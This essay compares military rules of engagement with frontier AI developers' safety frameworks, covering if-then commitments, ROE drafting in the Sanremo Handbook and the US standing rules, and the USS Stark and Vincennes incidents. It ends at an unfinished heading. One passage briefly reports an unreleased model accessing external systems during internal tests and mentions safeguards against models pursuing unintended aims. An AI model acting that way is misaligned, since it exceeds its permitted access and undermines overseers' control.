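# Binding conduct rules for AI developers, modelled on military rules of engagement

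## What rules of engagement are and what AI developers have instead

Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its armed forces on when they may use force and within what limits. The companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, have no rules by that name, but since 2023 many have published safety frameworks. These are policies on how a company will test its models for catastrophic risks and limit the risks it finds. It is an open question how firmly such a policy binds the company that wrote it, and military rules are a useful comparison.

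Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces the text of a laminated card, dated January 2003, that all US soldiers and Marines in Iraq received. Before engaging a target they needed "positive identification", meaning "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Without it, they had to ask the next higher commander for a decision.

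OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made a similar commitment in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the resulting risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the definition of High for biology and chemistry in its comparison of frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches that level if it gives novices with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat.

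Both rules bar an action until a condition holds, but they differ in who decides doubtful cases. The soldier refers the question to a superior who is less directly involved. An OpenAI employee may well have to ask a superior too, but the company has nobody above it to ask, and it decides for itself what counts as a sufficient reduction in risk.

### What goes into rules of engagement

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, starts from US military doctrine, which defines the rules as directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, US forces will start or continue combat. The rules also cover more than combat. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers model rules that any nation can choose from for its forces, including rules on where units may position themselves, when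 troops may detain someone and whether they may carry weapons. Many of these rules permit actions rather than prohibit them. In some countries rules of engagement are lawful commands, and in others they are only guidance.

The United States has a permanent baseline, the standing rules of engagement, and adjusts it for each mission with supplemental measures, which grant or withhold a specific authority. Much of the baseline concerns self-defence. A unit may respond with force to an attack or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. An imminent threat need not be immediate, and forces at any level may have to judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they know at the time.

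Policy, the mission and the law all shape the content of rules of engagement. Political leaders may forbid certain targets or weapons to avoid escalation or to keep world opinion on their side. A unit abroad only for an exercise may be authorised to use force only in self-defence. The rules must stay within the law and are sometimes stricter than it requires. The Iraq card seems to mix all three influences. Its ban on engaging anyone who has surrendered restates international law. Troops were also not to target roads, bridges and pipelines unless self-defence required it or their commander ordered it. If they had to fire on this infrastructure to engage a hostile force, they were to disable it and, if possible, avoid destroying it. That instruction is harder to derive from law alone, and probably reflected a wish to leave the country with working infrastructure after the war.

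### Law from outside, orders from inside

Soldiers are bound by both the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement. The law of armed conflict comes from treaties and long-standing custom among states, and it binds all forces whatever their governments prefer. Rules of engagement are orders a state gives its own forces. They may be stricter than the law, but they may not permit anything it forbids.

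The law forbids an attack if the civilian harm that commanders expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so it tolerates some harm. A commander may set a stricter standard and prohibit any attack in which damage to civilians is foreseeable. But according to Cole and colleagues, rules of engagement must never permit targeting that the law does not. Similarly, officers further down the chain of command may restrict the rules they receive but cannot authorise their troops to exceed them.

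The external constraint on an AI developer is statute, which a legislature writes and the company cannot opt out of. The company also writes its own internal constraint, the safety framework. A rule can be binding even if the organization it governs wrote it. States write their own rules of engagement, for example, and their soldiers must still obey them.

Military rules of engagement bind at least partly because superiors write them and the people below cannot relax them. A safety framework could bind an engineer or a product team in the same way. Binding a company's top executives is harder, because the people who want to release a model may also be able to amend the policy. A president can change rules of engagement too, but the law of armed conflict still applies afterward, whereas a developer that loosens its framework is bound only by whatever statutes apply, and those may require very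 little.

A statute can also make a developer's framework legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write their own framework, publish it and comply with it. Laws of this kind need a more precise definition of a frontier developer than "trains the most capable models", and some use computing power or revenue.

One advantage of the frameworks over rules of engagement is that anyone can read them. Governments generally classify the rules of engagement for actual operations, and much of the US baseline is secret, so outsiders often cannot know what the rule was until something has gone wrong, if they find out at all.

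### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability. That level is called the capability threshold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as limiting who may use it, monitoring how people use it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft.

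*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a detailed example. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such commitments the year before and had been encouraging companies to adopt them. In the example, a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The storage condition matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training.

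Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive. The second group believes the commitment will require little beyond some testing.

Testing is also the weakest part of the idea. An ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those is probably a long way from the threshold, but a good score is much harder to interpret. A model may also look harmless until someone prompts it better. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by introducing the safeguards when tests show that the model is near the threshold, without waiting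 for proof that it has crossed it.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone build a biological weapon. This is reasonable evidence that the commitments can change what a company does, though the account of the safeguards comes from the developers.

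Developers also use models inside the company for research, coding and testing. A rule that applies only at public release would miss this internal deployment, which may begin before any outsider has access. OpenAI's framework has a second threshold, "Critical", at which the company must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release. The rule could be clearer for models at the High level in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, the framework "probably" requires safeguards before large-scale internal use, in this case against a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Internal use carries practical risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased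 model accessed external systems during internal tests.

The frameworks are recent. METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023 and the first company policy to September of that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. When Karnofsky wrote in September 2024, three developers had relatively detailed ones: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, and METR listed twelve that December. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try them out and work through their problems, and that regulators might later enforce them.

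### Seven questions to ask of a rule

How binding a rule is depends on much the same things whether a general or a chief executive issues it. Seven questions cover most of them.

1. Who issues the rule, and can the bound party rewrite it? A platoon leader could not redraft the Iraq card. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's web page on its policy, lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework in August 2026. Revision is no fault in itself, and military planners are supposed to review their rules continuously. The worry is a party that can loosen the rule at the moment when it wants to do what the rule forbids.

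2. Is the trigger stated in advance, so that an outsider can check it? If it is not, the bound party can decide afterwards that the rule never applied. Hostile intent and capability thresholds both leave room for judgement. They differ in what people are judging, since soldiers assess the conduct of a stranger and a developer assesses its own product, which it would usually like to sell.

3. What holds when the rule is silent? No drafter foresees everything, so the default may decide the hardest cases. Under the US standing rules a commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. Cole and colleagues chose the opposite default for their model rules, under which silence means no authority beyond self-defence. A framework that lists biological weapons and cyberattacks raises the same problem when a model turns out to be dangerous in some third way.

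4. Who grants exceptions, and is the request recorded? Even a good rule will sometimes fit badly, and people who have no proper way to ask will be tempted to improvise. Under the Iraq card, troops who wanted to seize a civilian's car needed permission from a company-level commander and had to give the owner a receipt. A written trace of that sort lets someone establish later who allowed what.

5. Are people trained on it? A soldier in a crisis has no time to consult a card. The US Army chapter accordingly recommends rehearsal over classroom teaching, for example at a mock checkpoint where role players grow agitated and may eventually open fire. At an AI company the people who need the practice would include the engineer who sees a worrying test result in the middle of a training run.

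6. Who inspects? A breach that only the bound party can see may never come to light. The Iraq card told soldiers to report violations of the law of war, which is worth something but depends on the willingness of colleagues to speak up. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks that it compared, and summarised them as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight.

7. What is the penalty? Where rules of engagement are lawful commands, a soldier who breaks them has disobeyed an order and may face military justice. A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework risks embarrassment and perhaps some customers. Anything beyond that depends on whether a law or a contract has attached a cost to the broken promise, and on whether anyone is prepared to enforce it.

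## Drafting rules of engagement in the US standing rules and the Sanremo Handbook

Drafters settle four of the seven questions before a unit deploys: who issues the rules, what triggers them, what applies in situations they don't cover, and who may grant exceptions. The US standing rules and the Sanremo Handbook show how.

Cole and colleagues, serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, wrote the Sanremo Handbook because officers came to international courses knowing either very little about rules of engagement or only a classified national set that they could not discuss. The handbook is not binding. The US Naval War College's journal has since published a similar guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

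Unlike the Sanremo Handbook, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) is binding. It is the American baseline, and military lawyers cite it as CJCSI 3121.01B. The drafting procedure is broadly similar in both documents, but most of the American menu of rules is secret, so the Sanremo version is easier to follow from start to finish.

### From a mission to a list of rules

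Drafting starts in a planning cell. The Sanremo Handbook puts operations staff in charge of it and adds legal advisers, policy advisers and any specialists the mission needs, such as experts in air or cyber operations. Under the US standing rules, the operations directorate runs the cell and a military lawyer assists. The lawyer works out the legal basis for the mission and keeps the rules within it, but the commander is responsible for the result. Operations staff know best what the units will have to do, but they might also be inclined to write themselves generous rules, which is presumably one reason someone else approves the rules.

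The cell lists the tasks in the mission statement and decides whether the operation counts as an armed conflict, since that determines which law applies. It also checks which rules are already in force. After these steps, it opens the compendium, a menu of numbered rules covering subjects from self-defence to outer space. Each series of rules covers one activity and usually offers a range of options. In the series on warning shots, for example, rule 23 A prohibits them, 23 C permits them to make someone comply with a particular instruction, and 23 D simply permits them.

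Five series are compulsory: individual self-defence, defence of the unit, protection of other people, warnings, and the carrying of weapons. The drafters must pick a rule from each, even if it is the prohibition. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule on using force to accomplish it, and an armed conflict needs rules on targets and on neutrals. Without these requirements, a set of rules could omit the protection of civilians, and troops could not tell whether the drafters had decided against it or forgotten it.

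The cell then goes through the series that the handbook suggests for the environment and the task, and checks the rest of the menu for anything it has missed. If no rule fits, it writes one under a spare number. Many rules contain the word "SPECIFY" in brackets, which the drafters have to replace with a specific detail, such as a distance, a type of weapon or a nationality. Finally, they compare the rules with the list of tasks. If a unit could not do its job within the rules, the cell revises them and checks again before it asks for approval.

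### Rule 12 C from blank to pocket card

The handbook's running example is an imaginary naval mission, Operation Restore Stability, which enforces United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Its sailors will board merchant ships and may find people there who need protection from someone else. Self-defence rules cover the boarding party, but protecting strangers is a separate matter because some countries' laws restrict the use of force for that purpose.

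Series 12 covers the use of force to protect others. Rule 12 A prohibits it, 12 B permits only non-deadly force, and 12 D permits deadly force to prevent a serious crime against specified people. The Restore Stability example uses 12 C, which in its blank form permits deadly force "for the protection of others of (SPECIFY group)". The finished rule permits it "for the protection of persons on boarded vessels". The permission also covers every lesser degree of force that the law allows.

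With the blank filled in, the rule allows a sailor to shoot to save a merchant crewman on a ship that the force has boarded. It does not cover fishermen under attack in a nearby boat, so a captain who wanted to help them would have to find the authority elsewhere or ask for it.

The handbook's model pocket card for self-defence includes the rule as one line of a list, without its number. The card permits deadly force in response to a hostile act or hostile intent against "you", "members of your unit" or a third group that the drafters fill in. For this operation, the line for the third group would name people on boarded vessels, perhaps in plainer words.

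The card also names an attack as the trigger. Rule 12 C does not, because Cole and colleagues define protection of others elsewhere in the handbook as defence against an attack or an imminent one. A sailor on a ladder does not have the definitions to hand, so the trigger has to be on the card. The remaining lines give the exact warning to shout if there is time, and tell the sailor to fire only aimed shots, use no more force than the threat requires and take care not to injure anyone else.

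### Retained rules and the three messages

Some rules in the example require a senior officer's approval. Captains may use Rule 24 B, which permits disabling fire to stop a ship from manoeuvring without sinking it, only with specific approval from the commander of the operation. The approval can cover a single case or a whole period, area or mission. The commander gives it by the quickest means available and confirms it formally. Boarding a suspect ship without its agreement, under Rule 93 G, requires approval from a still more senior officer, the commander of the multinational force. If a ship refuses to stop, the captain can fire warning shots at once without asking either officer.

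National authorities, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations with its members' agreement, must approve the whole set of rules. In a multinational force, each government approves the rules for its own ships, and these can differ widely. In the handbook's sample table for four imaginary nations, Nation C's ships may not fire warning shots, Nation A's need permission to do so, and only Nation D's may board other vessels. So the force commander has to consider which ship to send as well as what it should do.

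Commanders also need to change the rules as missions change, and the handbook provides three standard messages for doing so. Any commander in the operational chain may send a request upwards. The request must explain why the new rule is necessary and what will happen without it. Headquarters replies with an authorisation message, which it also uses to refuse requests. The commander then sends the force an implementation message, and may add restrictions or withhold part of what headquarters has granted. All three messages have a serial number and the same five paragraphs: the justification, the new rules, any cancelled rules, the rules still in force and further remarks. Because every message lists all the current rules, a commander needs to keep only the latest one.

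In the example, warships from a second country, Bravo, are harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander requests two new rules. Rule 20 D permits deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F, which the commander wrote under a spare number in the compendium, would allow ships to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. Headquarters grants 20 D but refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending.

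That refusal shows why people must ask for permission. A captain who sees smugglers slip into Bravo's waters has good reason to follow them but may know nothing about the diplomacy. The sample reply also seems to contain a misprint, since its first paragraph grants "20C" but the rule set out below it is 20 D. Messages must give the full text of each rule they request or authorise, so the intention is still clear.

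The American procedure is similar, and *Rules of Engagement*, the US Army chapter for military lawyers, gives practical advice on getting a request approved. Lawyers should be especially careful about requesting anything that only the President or the Secretary of Defense can grant, because people at that level have already thought hard about it. A good argument is that the unit has a mission the original planners could not have foreseen. It also helps to call the lawyers at higher headquarters first, because they may know that the existing rules already give the authority or that the request has no chance. Intermediate headquarters can turn a request down before it reaches anyone with the power to approve it.

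An AI company could easily copy much of this. An engineer who wanted to depart from a safeguard would write down the reason and the consequences of a refusal, and a named superior would answer in writing. It would be harder to copy a headquarters whose concerns differ from those of the person asking. If everyone up to the chief executive wants the model released on time, the procedure may not accomplish much.

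### What silence means

The US standing rules and the Sanremo Handbook have opposite defaults, as their treatment of unobserved indirect fire shows. This is shelling a target that the gunners cannot see, with nobody watching where the shells land. Under the Sanremo Handbook, troops may not do this unless a rule authorises it. In the US Army chapter's example, a task force commander receives rules that do not restrict unobserved fire, so the troops may use it unless the commander adds a supplemental measure restricting it.

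Both defaults have exceptions. Under the Sanremo Handbook, ships may exercise their ordinary rights of navigation without a rule permitting it, and troops who have authority to use force may fire directly at a target they can see unless a rule restricts it. Under the American rules, some weapons and tactics require approval from the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the four-star officer in charge of a region such as the Middle East).

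American supplemental measures therefore work in two ways. Measures reserved for those senior figures are generally permissive, since the activity is restricted until one of them allows it. Measures delegated to lower commanders are restrictive, so the activity is allowed until someone limits it. If the rules don't mention a particular weapon, an officer has to know which kind of measure covers it to tell whether its use is allowed.

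The US instruction also reverses its default at home. When American forces help civil authorities inside the United States or guard a military base, they follow the standing rules for the use of force, which require the Secretary of Defense's permission for any weapon or tactic not already approved. This is probably because waiting for permission in combat abroad can lose a battle, while troops at home mostly deal with fellow citizens, so a mistake is very serious, and they more often have time to ask.

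If that is right, the restrictive default seems better suited to an AI developer's release decisions. A delay costs the company money and may lose it customers, and it keeps a useful product from people for a while, but it seldom puts anyone in immediate danger.

### Why commanders may tighten the rules but not loosen them

In the US, the combatant commander adapts the standing rules to a region, a task force commander adapts them to an operation, and so on down to the individual soldier. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the soldier's rules card to a Russian nesting doll that has to fit inside the rules of every commander above. It quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, as saying that up to nine levels may add to the standing rules.

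Commanders at all these levels can tighten the rules but not exceed them, partly because they can pass on only the authority they have received. The limit also protects purposes that subordinates may not know about. If the captains of Restore Stability could have granted themselves rule 50 F, the refusal from headquarters would have had no effect. By contrast, a captain who bans warning shots does not override anyone's decision. Commanders who think the rules are too tight can request a change, but must obey the existing rules in the meantime.

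However, tightening the rules may also leave a unit unable to finish its task, or make its soldiers hesitate when they should act. The American rules let commanders at every level add restrictions, but the commanders must notify the Secretary of Defense, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "as soon as practicable". They do not have to wait for an answer before the restriction takes effect.

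The standing rules give no reason for this duty, but two seem plausible. First, if nine levels each take away a little authority out of caution, the soldier at the bottom may have far less of it than the Secretary approved, and the Secretary would be planning operations on a false assumption about what the troops can do. Second, some restrictions affect soldiers' own safety. The US Army chapter mentions the duty to notify straight after explaining that a soldier's individual right of self-defence is not absolute.

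Both documents treat self-defence as a special case. American supplemental measures can limit the force that a commander uses to accomplish the mission, but not the commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. The model rules for Restore Stability open with a similar statement. International law and the domestic law of every country recognise a right of self-defence. It is probably just as important that no drafter can foresee every attack, and that a unit under fire cannot wait for a reply to a request. Protecting self-defence also lets drafters be strict about everything else, because a strict rule will not leave a unit under attack waiting for permission to shoot back.

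The right of self-defence is strongest for units. An American commander may order soldiers acting as part of a unit not to fire in self-defence, and some countries let higher authorities limit even the unit's right. Under the US rules, a unit may also defend other US forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise it to defend foreign troops or civilians. In practice, the limits of the US right depend on judgements of hostile intent, and officers may well disagree about these.

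The nearest equivalent to the right of self-defence at an AI company might be a standing right to halt a test or training run that is going wrong, without asking anyone first. It too would cover emergencies that the other rules did not anticipate.

### How to word a rule

Much of the advice in the US Army chapter is about what to leave out of rules of engagement. Strategy does not belong in them because commanders have better ways to explain their thinking, and tactics do not because a rule that prescribes how to fight takes away flexibility the commander may need. Safety steps for particular weapons go in a unit's standard procedures.

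Drafters should also avoid restating the law of armed conflict, which binds the troops anyway. They may emphasise a point that matters especially for one operation, as the American rules for the 1991 Gulf War did with cultural property. Cole and colleagues leave the front of their armed conflict card for the mission and print a short code of conduct on the back, covering matters such as humane treatment of detainees and a ban on war trophies.

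The remaining text should be easy to understand, remember and apply under stress, with as few qualifications as possible. The American instruction calls for "maximum flexibility" and "clear, unambiguous guidance" in the same sentence, but the two often conflict because flexible rules leave more to judgement. Even the very plain Sanremo cards qualify the requirement to give a warning with "if time and circumstances permit". The Army chapter accepts that some qualifications are necessary and suggests putting them in separate sentences.

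Its instructions for pocket cards apply the same principles more strictly. Each sentence should be a short command with one idea, common words and no unusual abbreviations. The card should focus on what is specific to the mission. It should usually name any declared hostile forces, whom troops may attack without waiting for a hostile act, and the people and property that troops may defend with deadly force. It should usually also explain when to detain someone and what to do with them afterwards. The cards are unclassified, so drafters may have to leave some of this off.

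A card can also go out of date. The chapter suggests printing each new version on a different colour of card and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. If planners know the rules for later phases of an operation, they should put the rules for all phases on one card. The card is only a reminder for people who have trained on the rules.

### Status, secrecy and age

Some countries treat rules of engagement as orders and others only as guidance, so the same sentence from the Sanremo Handbook's menu of rules may bind one ship in a multinational force more firmly than another.

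Almost everyone who reviewed the Sanremo drafts thought the rules for real operations had to be secret. An enemy who knows when troops must hold their fire can take advantage of it. But secrecy also makes it harder to get the rules to everyone who needs them, and under the American instruction, staff are to classify the rules at the lowest level they can.

The American baseline, CJCSI 3121.01B, took effect on 13 June 2005, after earlier editions in 1994 and 2000, and appears to be still in force. Just Security gave 2005 as the date of the latest update in its response to a September 2025 speech in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, attacked "stupid rules of engagement". In March 2026, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described the instruction as the backbone of the American system.

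The baseline in the US standing rules may have lasted partly because commanders rarely need to change it. They can adapt the rules to a new war with supplemental measures. Hegseth could loosen the rules considerably in the same way, by changing those for particular regions and missions. AI developers have mostly revised the main document instead, as Google DeepMind has done repeatedly. Some of that is natural in a young field, but when a company keeps its permanent commitments and its current settings in one document, outsiders have to compare whole versions to find out whether a commitment has changed.

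## Interpreting rules of engagement on the USS Stark and the USS Vincennes

In the late 1980s, American warships in the Persian Gulf were allowed to fire first at an aircraft that was about to attack them. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark let an Iraqi jet approach, and its missiles killed 37 crew members. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down with about 290 people on board. Investigators found the rules adequate both times. Both crews had misjudged the aircraft they faced, and careful drafting of rules can only partly prevent such errors.

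### Hostile acts, hostile intent and imminence

American forces may respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. The US Army chapter *Rules of Engagement* defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, including force that directly impedes a unit's mission. The current definitions date from 2005, but the crews of the ships in the Gulf applied a similar test.

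A ship that waits for a hostile act may not survive it. The first missile reached the Stark about two minutes after the pilot fired, and the crew realised too late what was happening. Captains therefore have to judge hostile intent, which they can only infer from how an aircraft behaves. They judge it on the facts known at the time, so a captain who acts sensibly on false information can still comply with the rule.

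### The Stark, 17 May 1987

The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the report of the Stark investigation with many passages blacked out, but parts of the rules are legible. The captain was responsible for taking all possible measures to protect his ship. One line reads: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The crew had to ask potentially hostile aircraft for their identity and intentions, and to repeat the request until they got a satisfactory answer or a formal warning became appropriate. If a pilot ignored the radio, they had to try to get his attention another way.

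Staff officers had told the crew in February that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. On 16 May the captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack flights.

The next evening, soon after 20:00, Brindel learned that an Iraqi jet was flying south, about 200 nautical miles away. At 20:15 he visited the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracked contacts and controlled weapons. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge there, to watch the jet closely. Just before 21:00 Brindel went to his cabin, and at about the same time the ship's own radar picked up the jet, 70 miles out.

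At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four miles of the ship. The jet's radar also locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later, with the jet 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief said, "No, wait". At 21:05 the pilot turned towards the Stark, but nobody in the room noticed.

The pilot fired his first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for something on the surface. Moncrief now saw the turn and sent for the captain, but nobody could find him. At 21:08 the crew sent two radio challenges, neither in the required wording, and the pilot fired again. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than a minute later. The crew never fired a weapon. The ship's second-in-command had been in the room for about five minutes, waiting to discuss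 administrative matters, and had to give up his seat when an officer needed the weapons console.

Moncrief had expected, with some reason, that the jet would fly past, and his team was preparing to record data for a routine report. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 such missions in nine months without attacking an American warship, and American radar crews classed their aircraft as "strike support" rather than hostile.

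But another American crew had handled a similar approach much better three days earlier. When an Iraqi jet came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew asked it to identify itself. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The precautions may not have deterred him, but they had little downside and kept the ship ready.

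The investigators' opinions are among the blacked-out passages, but the Naval Institute quotes some of them from an earlier unclassified version. The investigators found the rules "sufficient" for the Stark to warn the jet and defend itself without taking the first hit. They criticized the crew instead, saying the captain had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and his team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated".

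The Iraqi pilot may also have been following a rule. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, where Iraq considered any ship hostile. American officials said tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone.

### What changed before July 1988

After the attack, commanders received revised rules, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them. In September 1987 the United States also warned airlines and governments that aircraft that ignored its ships' radio calls could be at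 risk.

The Stark's rules had already allowed its captain to fire first, so the revision seems to have changed the rules' emphasis more than what they permitted. It probably made captains more worried about firing too late. The rules remain mostly secret, so it is hard to say more.

### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired at its helicopter. Its captain, Will Rogers, knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The table, based on the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony, compares what the crew believed about Flight 655 with what it was actually doing.

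| Time (GMT) | On the Vincennes | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Operators detect an aircraft 47 miles away and label it "unknown, assumed enemy". | Takes off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. |
| 06:49–06:50 | The crew begin radio warnings. An operator reports a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. | Transmits only a civilian code. |
| 06:51 | Rogers tells his superior he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The superior agrees, but wants a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement. | Climbs through 7,000 feet. |
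| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue. | Climbs through about 10,000 feet. |
| 06:53 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire. | Climbs from about 11,000 to 12,000 feet. |
| 06:54 | The ship launches two missiles. | The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. |

The false transponder reading probably had a technical cause. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He had also checked the airline schedule, but the flight was late.

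The reports of a descent are harder to explain. After consulting a psychiatrist and a physiologist, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously make new evidence fit. One sailor, convinced that the aircraft was a fighter, reported that it was descending when his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking his own console. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

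Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the correct rules, given the information he had. He recommended no change to the rules and no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, still wanted to give the air adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe opposed it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crist also thought the last report of a descent, which was mistaken, "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it had been decisive.

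I find it hard to agree fully with Crowe, because Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

 

The finding that Rogers followed the rules is fair to him, but it means a crew can comply with a rule about hostile intent and still kill 290 civilians. The errors reached the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found it was climbing and inside the corridor.

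### Why reading the rules was not enough

A rule about hostile intent does not specify how much weight a crew should give each sign. On the Vincennes, almost every sign of innocence was also compatible with an attack. The aircraft was in a civilian corridor, but corridors covered at least half of the Gulf and an attacker might hide in one. It emitted no fighter radar, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Even a civilian transponder code could be a disguise. If a crew dismisses each sign separately, an airliner may have no way to look harmless.

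Past experience can mislead too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. A crew could easily conclude that any aircraft worth challenging was probably military, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking Flight 655. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions. Two of his crew identified it as an airliner and said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember this. The Sides crew had many of the same facts as the Vincennes crew and reached the opposite conclusion, but their decision was easier because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

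### Martins's case for training

In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), Mark Martins, then an Army major and military lawyer, argued that the problem was "a matter of training, not lawyering". He wrote mainly about soldiers and marines but thought much of the argument could apply at sea.

Martins describes how troops may respond too tentatively to an attack, or strike too aggressively and harm innocent people. The Stark matches the first danger and the Vincennes the second. His example of a tentative response is the 1983 truck bombing in Beirut, which killed 241 marines and sailors. The sentries had contradictory rules and reacted hesitantly as the truck approached. A Defense Department commission concluded that the rules had "contributed to a mind-set" that made the force less ready.

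His example of the second comes from Somalia in 1993, where Specialist James Mowris killed an unarmed civilian who was running away. Mowris said he had been firing a warning shot, as the rules allowed. A court-martial sentenced him for negligent homicide, but the panel also said the rules had not been clear to the soldiers. It blamed the chain of command for the use of warning shots to stop civilians who were suspected only because they ran.

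Martins thought armies relied too heavily on a "legislative" model, in which superiors write rules and expect soldiers to interpret and obey them like statutes. People under stress have little capacity to interpret rules this way. Once the shooting starts, he argued, soldiers follow the principles that "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds", so the rules have to shape their responses mostly beforehand.

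He proposed four standing rules for every soldier, under the acronym RAMP: return fire with aimed fire; anticipate attack, using force first only when there are clear signs of hostile intent; measure the force used, if there is time; and protect with deadly force only human life, and property designated by the commander. Units would practise these rules in varied scenarios and use a standard format to add rules for particular missions.

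There are reasonable objections to this. The second rule still depends on recognising hostile intent, so shortening the text does not make the hardest judgement easier. Habits are also difficult to change when a unit moves from combat to peacekeeping. With Martins's standard format, soldiers could see what had changed, but they would still need time to practise the changes. Lawyers also remain necessary, because a court needs to know what the rule was before it can decide whether a soldier broke it.

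The Vincennes is perhaps the most serious problem for the argument, because its crew had trained. They had completed three exercises on the rules in May 1988 and had practised against small boats and terrorist aircraft. In one exercise they had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. The ship deployed early, so they missed two of the usual exercises, but Fogarty considered them adequately prepared. Training that consists mostly of simulated attacks could make people quicker to believe they are under attack, though nobody showed that this happened on the Vincennes.

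To improve training, Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. Crews would then have to practise holding fire as well as shooting.

### Graduated force at a checkpoint

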